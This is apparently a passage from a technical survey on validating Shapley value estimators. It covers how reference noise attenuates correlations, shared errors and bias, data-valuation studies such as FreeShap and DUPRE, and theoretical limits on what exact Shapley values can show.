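Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, estimated reference Shapley values for image patches and for training examples. For each image, cut into 196 patches, they ran KernelSHAP with 1 million sampled coalitions. For each training example, they averaged 10,000 marginal contributions. This took so much computation that they produced references for only 100 images and for 250 or 500 training examples. The image references alone took about 100 million predictions.

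The simplest way to make sure a run is long enough is to use far more samples than users normally would, as Covert and colleagues did. A more careful way is to compute each player's standard error and stop when the largest is small enough. For example, SIM-Shapley's limit of 2.5% of the range would allow a standard error of 0.25 points for the bank's applicant, whose six attributions are 10, 5, 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An error of that size hardly affects a Pearson correlation, but it can easily change the order of the last three features.

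A steady running average is a poor sign that sampling can stop. Between 10,000 and 10,100 sampled orders, an average typically moves by only a tenth of its standard error, so it looks about ten times as accurate as it is. A plot that compares a run with its own final value is no better, because the two always match at the end.

An unbiased estimator doesn't solve the problem, because it is right only on average over many runs, and a reference usually comes from a single run. In the three-player game, whose Shapley values are (2, 2, 1), a run of 100 orders could easily give (2.2, 1.8, 1). Against this reference, a method that returned the exact values would appear wrong by 0.2 for two of the three players.

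### How noise lowers a correlation

The effect of such noise on a correlation has a simple formula, which psychologists have used for over a century under the name attenuation. Write the estimate as *a* = α + *e* and the reference as *b* = φ + *f*. Here α is what the method would return without sampling noise, φ is the true Shapley value, and *e* and *f* are noise. The reliability of a set of values is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between players:

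$$R_a = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}, \qquad R_b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

If the noise on each side is independent of everything else, it adds nothing to the covariance, so Cov(*a*, *b*) = Cov(α, φ). It does add to both variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_a R_b}$$

Two independent runs of the same reference estimate the same true values, so *r*_true is 1 and the correlation between them equals the reliability of one run. If that correlation is 0.80, a method that returned the exact Shapley values would have an expected correlation of √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with either run. Averaging the two runs halves the noise variance. If the true variance is 1, the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the reliability rises to 1/1.125 ≈ 0.89, and the highest expected correlation rises to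 0.94. Raising that correlation to 0.99 would take about 12 times as many samples as the original run.

Independent noise in the reference lowers every method's expected Pearson correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one method over another, but it does narrow the gaps between their correlations. At a reliability of 0.80, true correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 shrink to 0.89 and 0.85, and a difference of 0.04 is hard to detect with only a few dozen players.

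Squared error is easier to repair, because noise in the reference adds its own variance to the measured error. Covert and colleagues derive this relation and extend it to biased references. If *L̃* is the measured squared error, *N* the noise variance of the reference and *B* its squared bias, the true squared error *L* satisfies

$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}-\sqrt{B}\right)^2 \le L \le \left(\sqrt{\tilde L-N}+\sqrt{B}\right)^2$$

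If the measured error is 5 and the reference has a noise variance of 1, the true error is 4 when the reference is unbiased, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 9 when the squared bias is 1.

### A noisy reference for language-model training data

References of this kind are hardest to compute when the players are training examples, because evaluating a coalition means training a model on it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, wanted to value the examples used to fine-tune BERT, a language model, for classification. A coalition's worth is the model's test accuracy after fine-tuning on those examples. Going through a single random order of 500 examples takes 500 rounds of fine-tuning.

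FreeShap replaces the fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new example from the labels of similar training examples. It measures similarity by how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. It computes a table of these similarities once for all pairs of examples, and the regression for each coalition then uses only the entries for that coalition's members.

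Wang and colleagues used an average over 200 sampled orders, with real fine-tuning, as their reference. For the runs with 500 training examples, they compared the values of 50 chosen at random, and they repeated everything three times. They also tested Gradient Shapley, a shortcut that limits training to one pass through the data. The datasets were film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and sentence pairs (MRPC and RTE).

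| Pearson correlation with the reference | FreeShap, 500 examples | FreeShap, 1,000 examples | Gradient Shapley, 500 examples | Gradient Shapley, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| MR | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| RTE | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

All eight correlations are lower with 1,000 examples than with 500. FreeShap's Spearman correlations also fell, except on MRPC, where the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise is responsible, in effect describing attenuation. Both sizes used the same number of sampled orders, so the values have a similar variance. But the values are larger with 500 examples, so fluctuations affect them less.

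The table allows a rough estimate of how much noise could lower the correlations. The estimate assumes that doubling the number of examples halves the spread of the true values, because twice as many examples share about the same gain in accuracy. It also assumes that FreeShap and the reference are equally noisy, and that their true correlation is the same at both sizes. The drop from 0.78 to 0.61 on RTE then implies a true correlation of 0.86, with reliabilities of 0.91 at the smaller size and 0.71 at the larger. For SST-2, the true correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.97 and 0.90. On these assumptions, most of the gap between SST-2's correlations and 1 comes from a real difference between kernel regression and fine-tuning. The figures are only illustrative, because FreeShap's correlations on these two datasets have standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.10 over the three trials, about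 as large as the drops.

The choice of examples adds uncertainty. Here the players are a sample, 50 out of 500, so Fisher's interval from the section on pooling makes sense. For a correlation of 0.70 in one trial, it runs from 0.52 to 0.82.

### Estimates that are better than a short reference

Covert and colleagues show that a method can be more accurate than the estimates it learned from. They compute a quick, noisy estimate of each training example's value, then train a neural network to predict these estimates from the examples. Similar examples tend to have similar true values but independent noise, so the network can average out much of the noise.

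In their most extreme test, the players were images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They defined an image's value as its average contribution to random datasets of 100 to 1,000 images. The network learned from estimates that used only five sampled contributions per image. These raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the 10,000-sample reference, while the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with it.

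The correlation of 0.58 also shows how accurate the reference is. If the samples are independent and unbiased, an estimate from five of them has a reliability of at least 0.58² = 0.34, so its noise variance is at most about twice the true variance. With 2,000 times as many samples, the noise variance is at most about a thousandth of the true variance, and the reliability is at least 0.999. The long run is therefore close enough to exact for this purpose. By the same calculation, the raw estimates would need about 19 samples per image to match the network.

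The next table applies the attenuation formula to independent references of different lengths, since a researcher might have used a shorter one. Only the last row contains reported correlations.

| Samples per image in the reference | Raw five-sample estimates | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The network's correlation with the five-sample reference is only 0.47, mostly because of error in the reference. The network's estimates are much closer to the true values than the reference is.

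The tests on image patches gave similar results. Covert and colleagues trained a network on KernelSHAP estimates from 512 coalitions per image, and its squared error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with about 20,000 coalitions. KernelSHAP's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so the error of the reference, which used a million coalitions, should be about 2% of the network's. For a reference with 100,000 coalitions, it would be about 20%, which is enough to distort a comparison with another good method.

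A fixed number of samples gives less accurate estimates as the number of training examples grows. Covert and colleagues used 50 samples per example on datasets of 250 to 10,000 examples, drawn from a particle-physics experiment and a census. The raw estimates became less accurate as the datasets grew, while the network kept a correlation of about 0.9. A reference computed with a fixed number of samples loses reliability in the same way. If 50-sample estimates had a correlation of only 0.2 with the true values, a 10,000-sample reference would have a reliability of 0.89. Even the exact values would then have a correlation of only 0.94 with that reference.

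### Errors that both sides share

The attenuation formula fails when the two sets of errors are related. Take a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25 on each side. With independent errors, the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, they add 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the covariance, and the result is

$$r = \frac{1+0.2}{1.25} = 0.96$$

The estimates are no better than before. Both they and the reference still have a correlation of 0.89 with the true Shapley values, so they correlate more closely with each other than with the true values.

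Reusing coalitions is the most direct cause. To save computation, a researcher might store the 200 feature orders used for the reference and test a short run made of the first 50. If a single order has a noise variance of 50 and the true values have a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.25 for the reference and 1 for the short run. The short run's correlation with the true values is then 0.71. An independent reference would give 0.63, which is too low, but the reference that contains the same 50 orders gives 0.79, which is too high. The overlap hardly matters when the short run uses only 5 of 10,000 orders.

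Using the same orders with and without a shortcut is the right choice when a researcher only wants to know whether the shortcut changes the result, because the sampling noise then cancels. Wang and colleagues had this kind of question when they introduced a faster way to invert FreeShap's matrices. The values it produced had a correlation of 0.998 with those from ordinary inversion. This supports using the faster inversion but doesn't show that FreeShap itself is accurate.

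A shared background sample has the effect described earlier for exact values, and a long run doesn't reduce it. In data valuation, a shared test set has an equivalent effect. For the census and physics data, Covert and colleagues measured the accuracy of every trained model on the same 100 held-out examples. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Anything unusual about those 100 examples affects the short runs, the long runs and the network. There is no error if the Shapley value is defined relative to those examples, but someone who wants to know which training examples help on new data would need a second test set to find out how much the values change.

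Estimators of the same family can also make similar mistakes. KernelSHAP is slightly biased in small samples, and methods that first fit decision trees to the worths tend to miss the same features of a game. In the OperatorSHAP experiments, RegressionMSR supplied the reference for fine grids and was also one of the methods tested, with a small budget. Any advantage this gave it may be small because the reference runs were so long, but nobody can tell from the correlations alone. The image tests by Covert and colleagues offer some reassurance about KernelSHAP. Although the reference came from KernelSHAP, networks trained on estimates from sampled orders improved on their training values about as much as networks trained on KernelSHAP estimates did.

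### Bias that repetition does not reveal

Sarpong and Commey point out that sampling can introduce bias as well as noise. Some biases, including KernelSHAP's, shrink as the sample grows, but others come from a fixed rule and remain however large the sample is. Truncated Monte Carlo, a popular estimator for training examples, stops going through an order once the coalition's worth is close to that of the full dataset, and counts all later contributions as zero. Wang and colleagues used this rule with FreeShap in their later applications but not in the comparison with the reference, so the correlations in the table are for a slightly different procedure from the one they applied.

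Covert and colleagues avoided truncation because it would bias both the training values and the network's predictions. But for the census and physics data, they set a minimum coalition size of five, since a model can't learn much from one or two examples. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the excluded sizes carry only 0.5% of the weight in Shapley's formula. But a model often improves most over its first few examples, so the effect on the values could be larger. The estimates and the reference both use this minimum, so a correlation between them can't show its effect.

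SGD-Shapley shows that a small total error can be misleading. It solves the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but in small steps. Each step draws a few coalitions, moves the attributions slightly in the direction that improves the fit, and restores their correct sum. On the image patches, SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators that Covert and colleagues compared. Yet the network trained on its output did worse than the output itself on all four measures, including Pearson and Spearman correlation. Networks trained on the other two estimators did better than their training values.

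The split into bias and variance explains how this can happen. If one estimator has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has no bias and a variance of 4, the first has the smaller squared error in a single run, 2 compared with 4. After averaging 100 runs, the first still has a squared error of 1.01, while the second has 0.04. A network averages over similar images in much the same way, as does a researcher who combines many short runs into a long-run reference. The estimator with the smallest error at a low budget can therefore be a bad choice for the reference.

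Covert and colleagues had already tuned SGD-Shapley so that it didn't diverge on any image. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which they cite for the method's bias, reports a comparison of 15 estimators with 100,000 samples each. The tabulated error was about 10 or less for 14 of them and about 15 trillion for SGD-Shapley, which suggests that the steps were too big and the attributions diverged. An error that large would be obvious in a reference. A moderate bias is more dangerous because repeated runs all arrive at nearly the same wrong values, so even a correlation of 0.99 between two runs doesn't show that either is accurate.

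Stopping rules can also miss bias. Fan and colleagues prove that each update in SIM-Shapley reduces the variance of the estimates by at least a fixed factor relative to plain sampling, and they use this result to decide when to stop. The result covers only variance, so the rule can't detect any bias from the method's penalty on large attributions.

### An exact reference for eight data owners

When the players are whole datasets instead of single examples, there may be few enough of them to train a model for every coalition, which removes the need for a long-run reference. *DUPRE* divides images from CIFAR-10 among eight owners, which makes 256 coalitions. Training a network for each took about three and a half hours in total. The method trains networks for 100 coalitions and predicts the worths of the others, assuming that coalitions with similar data have similar worths. It then puts the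 measured and predicted worths into Shapley's formula.

The resulting Shapley values had an average Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the exact ones. A simpler version that considers only which owners belong to a coalition, not what their data look like, reached 0.79. Training networks for ten more coalitions, chosen to reduce the uncertainty most, raised the method's correlation to 0.93. The reference values were computed without sampling coalitions, so sampling noise in them can't explain why the correlations are below 1, as it might for FreeShap. But the worths are still measured on trained networks, so they vary randomly, as discussed in connection with exact values.

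This clarity requires a small test, in which predicting the worths saved only about half of the computing time. At the same 49 seconds per coalition, an exact reference for 20 owners would take about 19 months. *DUPRE* also includes a test with 20 owners of film reviews, which uses 5,000 measured and 20,000 predicted worths. Its correlation there is 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the simpler version, although the simpler version has a slightly lower squared error. Because 20 owners form about a million coalitions, the reference in this test is probably an estimate. If so, we can conclude little from a difference of 0.03 without knowing how reliable the reference is.

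*DUPRE* also gives each Shapley value a standard deviation, based on how uncertain the predicted worths are. When the method samples coalitions as well, the two sources of error combine. With standard deviations of 0.3 from prediction and 0.4 from sampling, the total is 0.5 if the errors are independent. *DUPRE* gives the upper limit, which is 0.7 here and applies if the errors are perfectly correlated. A long-run reference could also include error bars, so that readers could see which differences between players it can resolve.

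### Repeating the reference and correcting for noise

A researcher can measure a reference's reliability without any extra computation by splitting the run. Instead of 200 sampled orders in one batch, one keeps two batches of 100 and correlates them. If the halves have a correlation of *h*, the reliability of their average is

$$R = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

so halves that correlate at 0.67 make a reference with a reliability of 0.80. Standard errors lead to the same number. If the values in a reference have a variance of 1.25 across players and an average squared standard error of 0.25, the share of true variance is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80. Either way, the researcher should calculate the reliability for the same players that appear in the comparison. Fifty very similar training examples have less true variance than fifty varied ones, and so a lower reliability at the same noise level.

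Once the reliabilities are known, we can correct the observed correlation for noise in the reference alone or in both the reference and the estimates. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.72, the reference has a reliability of 0.80, and the estimates have a reliability of 0.90. Dividing 0.72 by √0.80 gives 0.80, the correlation between the noisy estimates and the true values, which is the relevant figure for someone who will use these estimates. Dividing by √(0.80 × 0.90) gives 0.85, the correlation the method would reach with unlimited samples. A paper that reports only the second figure makes its estimates look more accurate than they are.

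Corrected correlations can exceed 1. If the reference really has a reliability of 0.85, nearly exact estimates will have an observed correlation of about 0.92. If the two halves of the reference happen to give a reliability of 0.80 instead, the corrected value is 0.92/0.89 = 1.03. A value slightly above 1 is therefore usually due to chance, but one far above 1 points to shared errors. In the example where shared errors raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.96, the estimates and the reference both have a reliability of 0.80, so the full correction gives 0.96/0.80 = 1.20. This value exceeds 1 only because the method in that example is otherwise perfect. A poor method with shared errors could have a corrected correlation of 0.9, which would raise no suspicion.

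The correction also magnifies uncertainty. At a reliability of 0.30, it divides by 0.55, which widens an interval of ±0.10 to ±0.18 even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliability itself. The formula is for Pearson correlations and is at best a rough guide for Spearman or precision at five, because noise changes ranks mainly where players have similar values. Longer runs are preferable to large corrections when compute allows.

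A second reference from a different kind of estimator can reveal bias that repeating the first estimator can't. Sampled orders and KernelSHAP estimate the Shapley value differently, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If long runs of the two differ by more than expected from their standard errors, at least one is biased or hasn't converged. If they agree, both could still be biased by a shared background sample, test set or minimum coalition size. The two estimators also need separately sampled coalitions.

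### Checks that need no reference

Some checks avoid reference values altogether. One uses the regression behind KernelSHAP, in which the Shapley values are the best-fitting attributions with the correct total. Let *E*(*a*) be the average squared difference between a coalition's worth and the prediction *v*(∅) plus its members' attributions, with coalitions drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights. For any attributions *a* with the correct total, working out the squares gives

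$$E(a)-E(\phi)=\frac{1}{2H_{n-1}}\sum_i (a_i-\phi_i)^2,\qquad H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$$

In the three-player game, the average squared misfit is 16/6 for the Shapley values (2, 2, 1) and 32/6 for the wrong estimate (4, 0, 1). Multiplying the difference, 8/3, by 2*H*₂ = 3 gives 8, the sum of the squared errors (2² + 2² + 0²).

*E*(φ) is unknown in practice, but it is the same for every method, so one can compare two methods without computing the true Shapley values. One draws new coalitions, evaluates them once and computes *E* for both sets of attributions. The set with the smaller *E* is closer to the true values. The coalitions must be new because an estimator such as KernelSHAP overfits the ones it has already used. The comparison doesn't show whether both methods are bad, and strong interactions make *E*(φ) large, so it may take many coalitions to see a difference. With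 196 players, one has to multiply the difference in fit by about 12, which also multiplies its noise. Covert and colleagues give a two-sided bound for regression objectives in general and note that it becomes less useful as the number of features grows.

Methods that predict the worths of coalitions directly are easier to check, because one can measure some of the predicted worths and compare. In a test with ten owners of film reviews, *DUPRE* measured the worths of 256 of the 1,024 coalitions and predicted the rest.

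| Method | Correlation of predicted with actual worths | Correlation of resulting Shapley values with exact ones |
|---|---|---|
| *DUPRE* | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Simpler version, using membership only | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Neural network, using membership only | −0.20 | −0.14 |

The two columns rank the methods in the same order, so the check on worths would have picked the best method without any Shapley values. *DUPRE* recommends setting aside some measured coalitions for this check. Good predictions of worths don't guarantee accurate Shapley values, though. If every non-empty coalition's predicted worth is too high by 1, the predictions still correlate perfectly with the actual worths, but Shapley's formula divides the extra 1 equally among the players. If the owners' true values are nearly equal, as is likely when reviews are divided at random, even small errors can change their order.

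Another way to check a method is to plant errors that it should find. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples, then inspected the data from lowest value to highest. In seven of eight experiments, they reached the flipped labels clearly sooner with FreeShap than with the competing methods. This evidence is useful to someone who wants to clean a dataset, and it doesn't depend on the noisy 200-order reference. But the test checks only whether the flipped examples rank near the bottom.

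## What agreement with exact Shapley values cannot show

A high correlation with exact Shapley values is evidence that a method approximates those values well. The correlation can't show whether those values explain the system, because the comparison treats them as correct.

### One model, several exact answers

Suppose a model uses only feature A, and feature B contains the same information, such as the same debts recorded in another currency. For one applicant, A raises the prediction 10 points above the average. If the value function replaces absent features independently of the present ones, B alone has a value of 0, so A gets all 10 points and B gets 0. If the value function conditions on the present features, A and B each have a value of 10 alone, because either one reveals the other, so each gets 5 points.

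Now add two features that are independent of everything else and contribute 6 and 3 points. The exact Shapley values are (10, 0, 6, 3) with independent replacement and (5, 5, 6, 3) with conditioning. The Pearson correlation between these two exact answers is 0.29, so an estimator that reproduced one of them without error would score poorly against the other.

The better choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which columns the model uses needs independent replacement, because it gives no credit to a column the model does not use. Someone who wants to know whether a model picks up information about ethnicity through postcodes may prefer conditioning, which credits a feature for the information it carries. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. They also describe a third, which replaces every absent feature with its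 value in a single reference case. In the bank's linear model, the applicant's debts of 25 thousand get +20 points if the reference applicant has debts of 15 thousand, and 0 if the reference applicant also has debts of 25 thousand.

Causal value functions give yet other answers. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When only education is present, independent replacement draws seniority as if education had no effect on it. Conditioning accounts for that effect, but it also changes the expected age, which education doesn't affect. A causal value function sets education to its actual value, lets seniority respond and leaves the distribution of age unchanged.

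The same approach gives a third exact answer for the bank's applicant if higher incomes lead people to borrow more, by 250 for each extra thousand of income, and nothing else links income and debts. Setting her income to 50 raises her expected debts from 15 to 17.5, but setting her debts to 25 leaves her expected income at the average of 40. The worths are *v*(∅) = 30, *v*(debts) = 50, *v*(income) = 30 and *v*(both) = 45.

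| How the value function fills in absent features | Debts | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | +20 | −5 |
| Given the features that are present | +15 | 0 |
| By intervention, if income affects debts | +17.5 | −2.5 |

Some causal methods also change which feature orders they average over. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Parafita and colleagues summarise, allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the bank computes A from B, B always joins first and gets all 10 points, even though the model uses only A.

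These methods need a causal graph. If the estimate and the exact values use the same graph, comparing them can't reveal a mistake in it. Parafita and colleagues also assume that every combination of feature values has a positive probability. Perfect copies break this assumption because A and B never differ, so no data can show what would happen if they did. For teams of agents, choosing a stand-in for an absent agent raises a similar problem.

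### A different validation set

When the players are training examples, their Shapley values also depend on the validation set, the labelled cases used to score each trained model. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) used a five-nearest-neighbour classifier and added random noise to the features of the validation cases without changing the training data. On one synthetic and six real datasets, the noise moved the Shapley values towards zero and left fewer training examples with a positive value.

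The earlier example with three training points shows how such shifts arise. The points are labelled right, wrong and right, from nearest to farthest, and with one neighbour their exact values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If noise moves the validation case so that the wrongly labelled point becomes the nearest, the exact values, in the same order, become 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Their total falls from 1 to 0 because the full training set now misclassifies the case. Some of the shift that Shen and colleagues found is therefore unavoidable, because efficiency requires the values to add up to the gain in the classifier's score, so noise that lowers the score also lowers the average value.

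Shen and colleagues trace the rest to changes in which training examples are nearest. For validation cases near the boundary between two classes, noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel. For cases further away, it mainly reduces the number of training examples with positive values. Correlation could fail to detect much of this, because it doesn't change when all values shrink equally.

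They also propose a correction that uses the clean validation set to restore the spread of the values and the share that are positive. The corrected values come close to the original ones on these two statistics, but this doesn't show that each training example gets its original value back. Anyone who has the clean set could also compute the values from it directly.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

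In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) object to exact Shapley values themselves. Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It behaves like an alarm that sounds when a maintenance switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has triggered. In the case they explain, the switch is off, no sensor has triggered and the alarm is silent.

They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if their actual values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no feature can be left out. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here the alarm stays silent when none of the three sensors has triggered, wherever the switch is, so the only minimal sufficient set consists of the three sensors and the switch is irrelevant.

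Marques-Silva and Huang compute Shapley values by defining a coalition's worth as the model's average output when the coalition's features are fixed at their actual values and all combinations of the other features are equally likely. With no features known, the chance of an alarm is 3/16, and knowing that the switch is off raises it to 3/8. The exact Shapley values are +0.172 for the switch and −0.120 for each sensor, so the switch has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

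The Shapley values can be partly defended because their signs are correct. Having the switch off does make an alarm more likely on average, and the quiet sensors outweigh this. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because, in this case, the switch does not keep the alarm silent and could not make it sound. Their objection is strongest when a tool ranks features by absolute value, as many do, because a technician would then see the switch listed as the main reason for the silence.

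Among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, 62% have at least one input where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. Each function has 16 inputs, however, and the problem affects at most about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks every other feature in only 0.16%. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes the reverse error, a relevant feature with a Shapley value of exactly 0, which occurs in 12% of the functions.

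*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but it does not establish which kinds of functions are affected. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so the percentages for four features are a poor estimate of how often users will encounter the problem.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the response that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, arguing that the values would still mislead people who use them to make decisions. It also quotes an influential early paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That claim was loosely worded, because the dummy-player axiom guarantees 0 only to a feature that never changes the worth of any coalition, and the switch changes the worth of several.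 The alarm example therefore violates no axiom, but it shows that the dummy-player axiom offers less protection than many users would expect.

The more constructive response is to change the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading results solely to the choice of value function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several replacements. In one, a coalition is worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, only coalitions with all three sensors are worth 1, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires in general that a feature's score be 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

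The new values for the alarm have a correlation of −1 with the old ones, whether or not we ignore the signs. Both sets are exact Shapley values for the same model and input. One drawback of the new value function is that it gives a coalition that makes the prediction 99% certain no more value than one that reveals nothing. Another is that the guarantee has to hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur, such as an applicant whose debts differ between two currencies.

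### What an attribution reveals about nearby predictions

People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. An applicant who learns that her debts added 20 points to her risk score may conclude that paying off a little of what she owes would lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

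Suppose two models predict an applicant's risk from her debts alone. She owes 25 thousand, and the reference applicant owes 15 thousand. In the first model, predicted risk rises steadily from 30% at 15 thousand to 50% at 25 thousand. In the second, it rises from 30% at 15 thousand to 60% at 20 thousand, then falls steadily to 50% at 25 thousand. Both models give her debts an exact Shapley value of +20 points, but paying off one thousand would lower her predicted risk by 2 points in the first model and raise it by 2 points in the second.

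The theorem generalises this example under four assumptions:

- The attribution method has the efficiency property. It is also linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value.
- The baseline, meaning the data that represent absent features, includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
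- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Under these assumptions, one can choose any local behaviour and any attribution for the feature, and find a model that has both. A user who sees only the attributions therefore can't reliably distinguish a model whose output rises with the feature from one whose output falls. Write sensitivity for the lowest probability of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity for the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model that has the alternative. Any test that uses only the attributions then satisfies

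$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for both.

The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that have efficiency and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of a broader claim, that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem is also a worst-case result. If the model is known to be linear, for example, the attributions reveal its behaviour correctly.

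Bilodeau and colleagues also look at average performance. One of their simple families contains the functions *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. For the prediction at *x* = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the exact Shapley value is (*a* − 1) − 0.75*a* = 0.25*a* − 1, and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, so the exact Shapley value would suggest the wrong direction for about 31% of these models.

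Their experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

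The alternative for questions of this kind is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough evaluations give reliable answers if the limit on how fast the model's output can change is known. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect over 90% of models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. A single feature needs far fewer, so the applicant could learn more from a few trial applications than from an exact Shapley value.

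The theorem doesn't affect users who only want to divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline among the features. In both models, the applicant's debts account for her 20 extra points.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A validation test compares an estimate with the exact Shapley values for one trained model. Retraining the model, even on the same data, can change those exact values. If A and B are identical copies of a feature, the first model may use only A and the second only B. Under independent replacement, the exact values for A and B could then be (10, 0) for the first model and (0, 10) for the second. An accurate estimator would score perfectly on both models, but someone using the rankings to learn about the data would draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

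*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete if, for each pair in a group of correlated features, some trained models give the first a higher attribution and others the second. A ranking is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, *stable* if it is the same for every trained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. (Other papers use "completeness" for the efficiency property.)

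Suppose feature A has a higher attribution than feature B in one model and a lower one in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that different models rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that this holds when correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, provided that random differences between training runs prevent exact ties. Correlation alone isn't enough, because if one of two correlated features is much more informative, every well-trained model may rank it first.

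Their measurements suggest that disagreement is nevertheless common. They define a pair's flip rate as the probability that two separately trained models rank it in opposite orders. If a share *p* of models ranks A first, the flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, they found a flip rate of 48%, which corresponds to a 60:40 split. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and expect the true share to be higher because their survey had limited power to detect instability.

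The predictions about the size of the effect are less reliable. For boosted trees, the formula predicts that the favoured feature should appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other feature when their correlation is 0.9. In simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which include a simplified picture of how trees choose their splits.

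One recommended remedy is to average the importance scores of about 25 separately trained models, which reportedly reduces the flip rate below 1%. Interchangeable features then end up nearly tied, so the ranking no longer orders every pair of features. For perfect copies, conditioning gives the same tie from a single model, because A and B get 5 points each whichever one the model uses. Both approaches suit a user interested in the data or the training procedure, but a bank explaining a decision by its deployed model still needs to know that this model uses A.

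### Other standards of truth

Testing explanations on data with planted features, such as the triangles pasted onto irrelevant backgrounds, doesn't require choosing a value function. Such a test can reveal that a value function gives the wrong kind of answer, which comparing explanations with that function's own exact Shapley values cannot do. But the test is fair only if the network learned to use the planted feature. If the data contain a copy of the feature, the network may rely on the copy instead, and an explanation that correctly reports this would score badly. Even when we know that the planted feature matters, we rarely know the correct attribution values, such as how much credit each of the triangle's three corners should get.

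Known causal roles are a more demanding standard. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to look for confounders, variables that affect both who receives a treatment and how well patients do. The players in its game are the patients' recorded characteristics. A coalition's worth is minus the average bias that remains when researchers compare treated and untreated patients who share only those characteristics. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to the total bias of a comparison that ignores all the characteristics.

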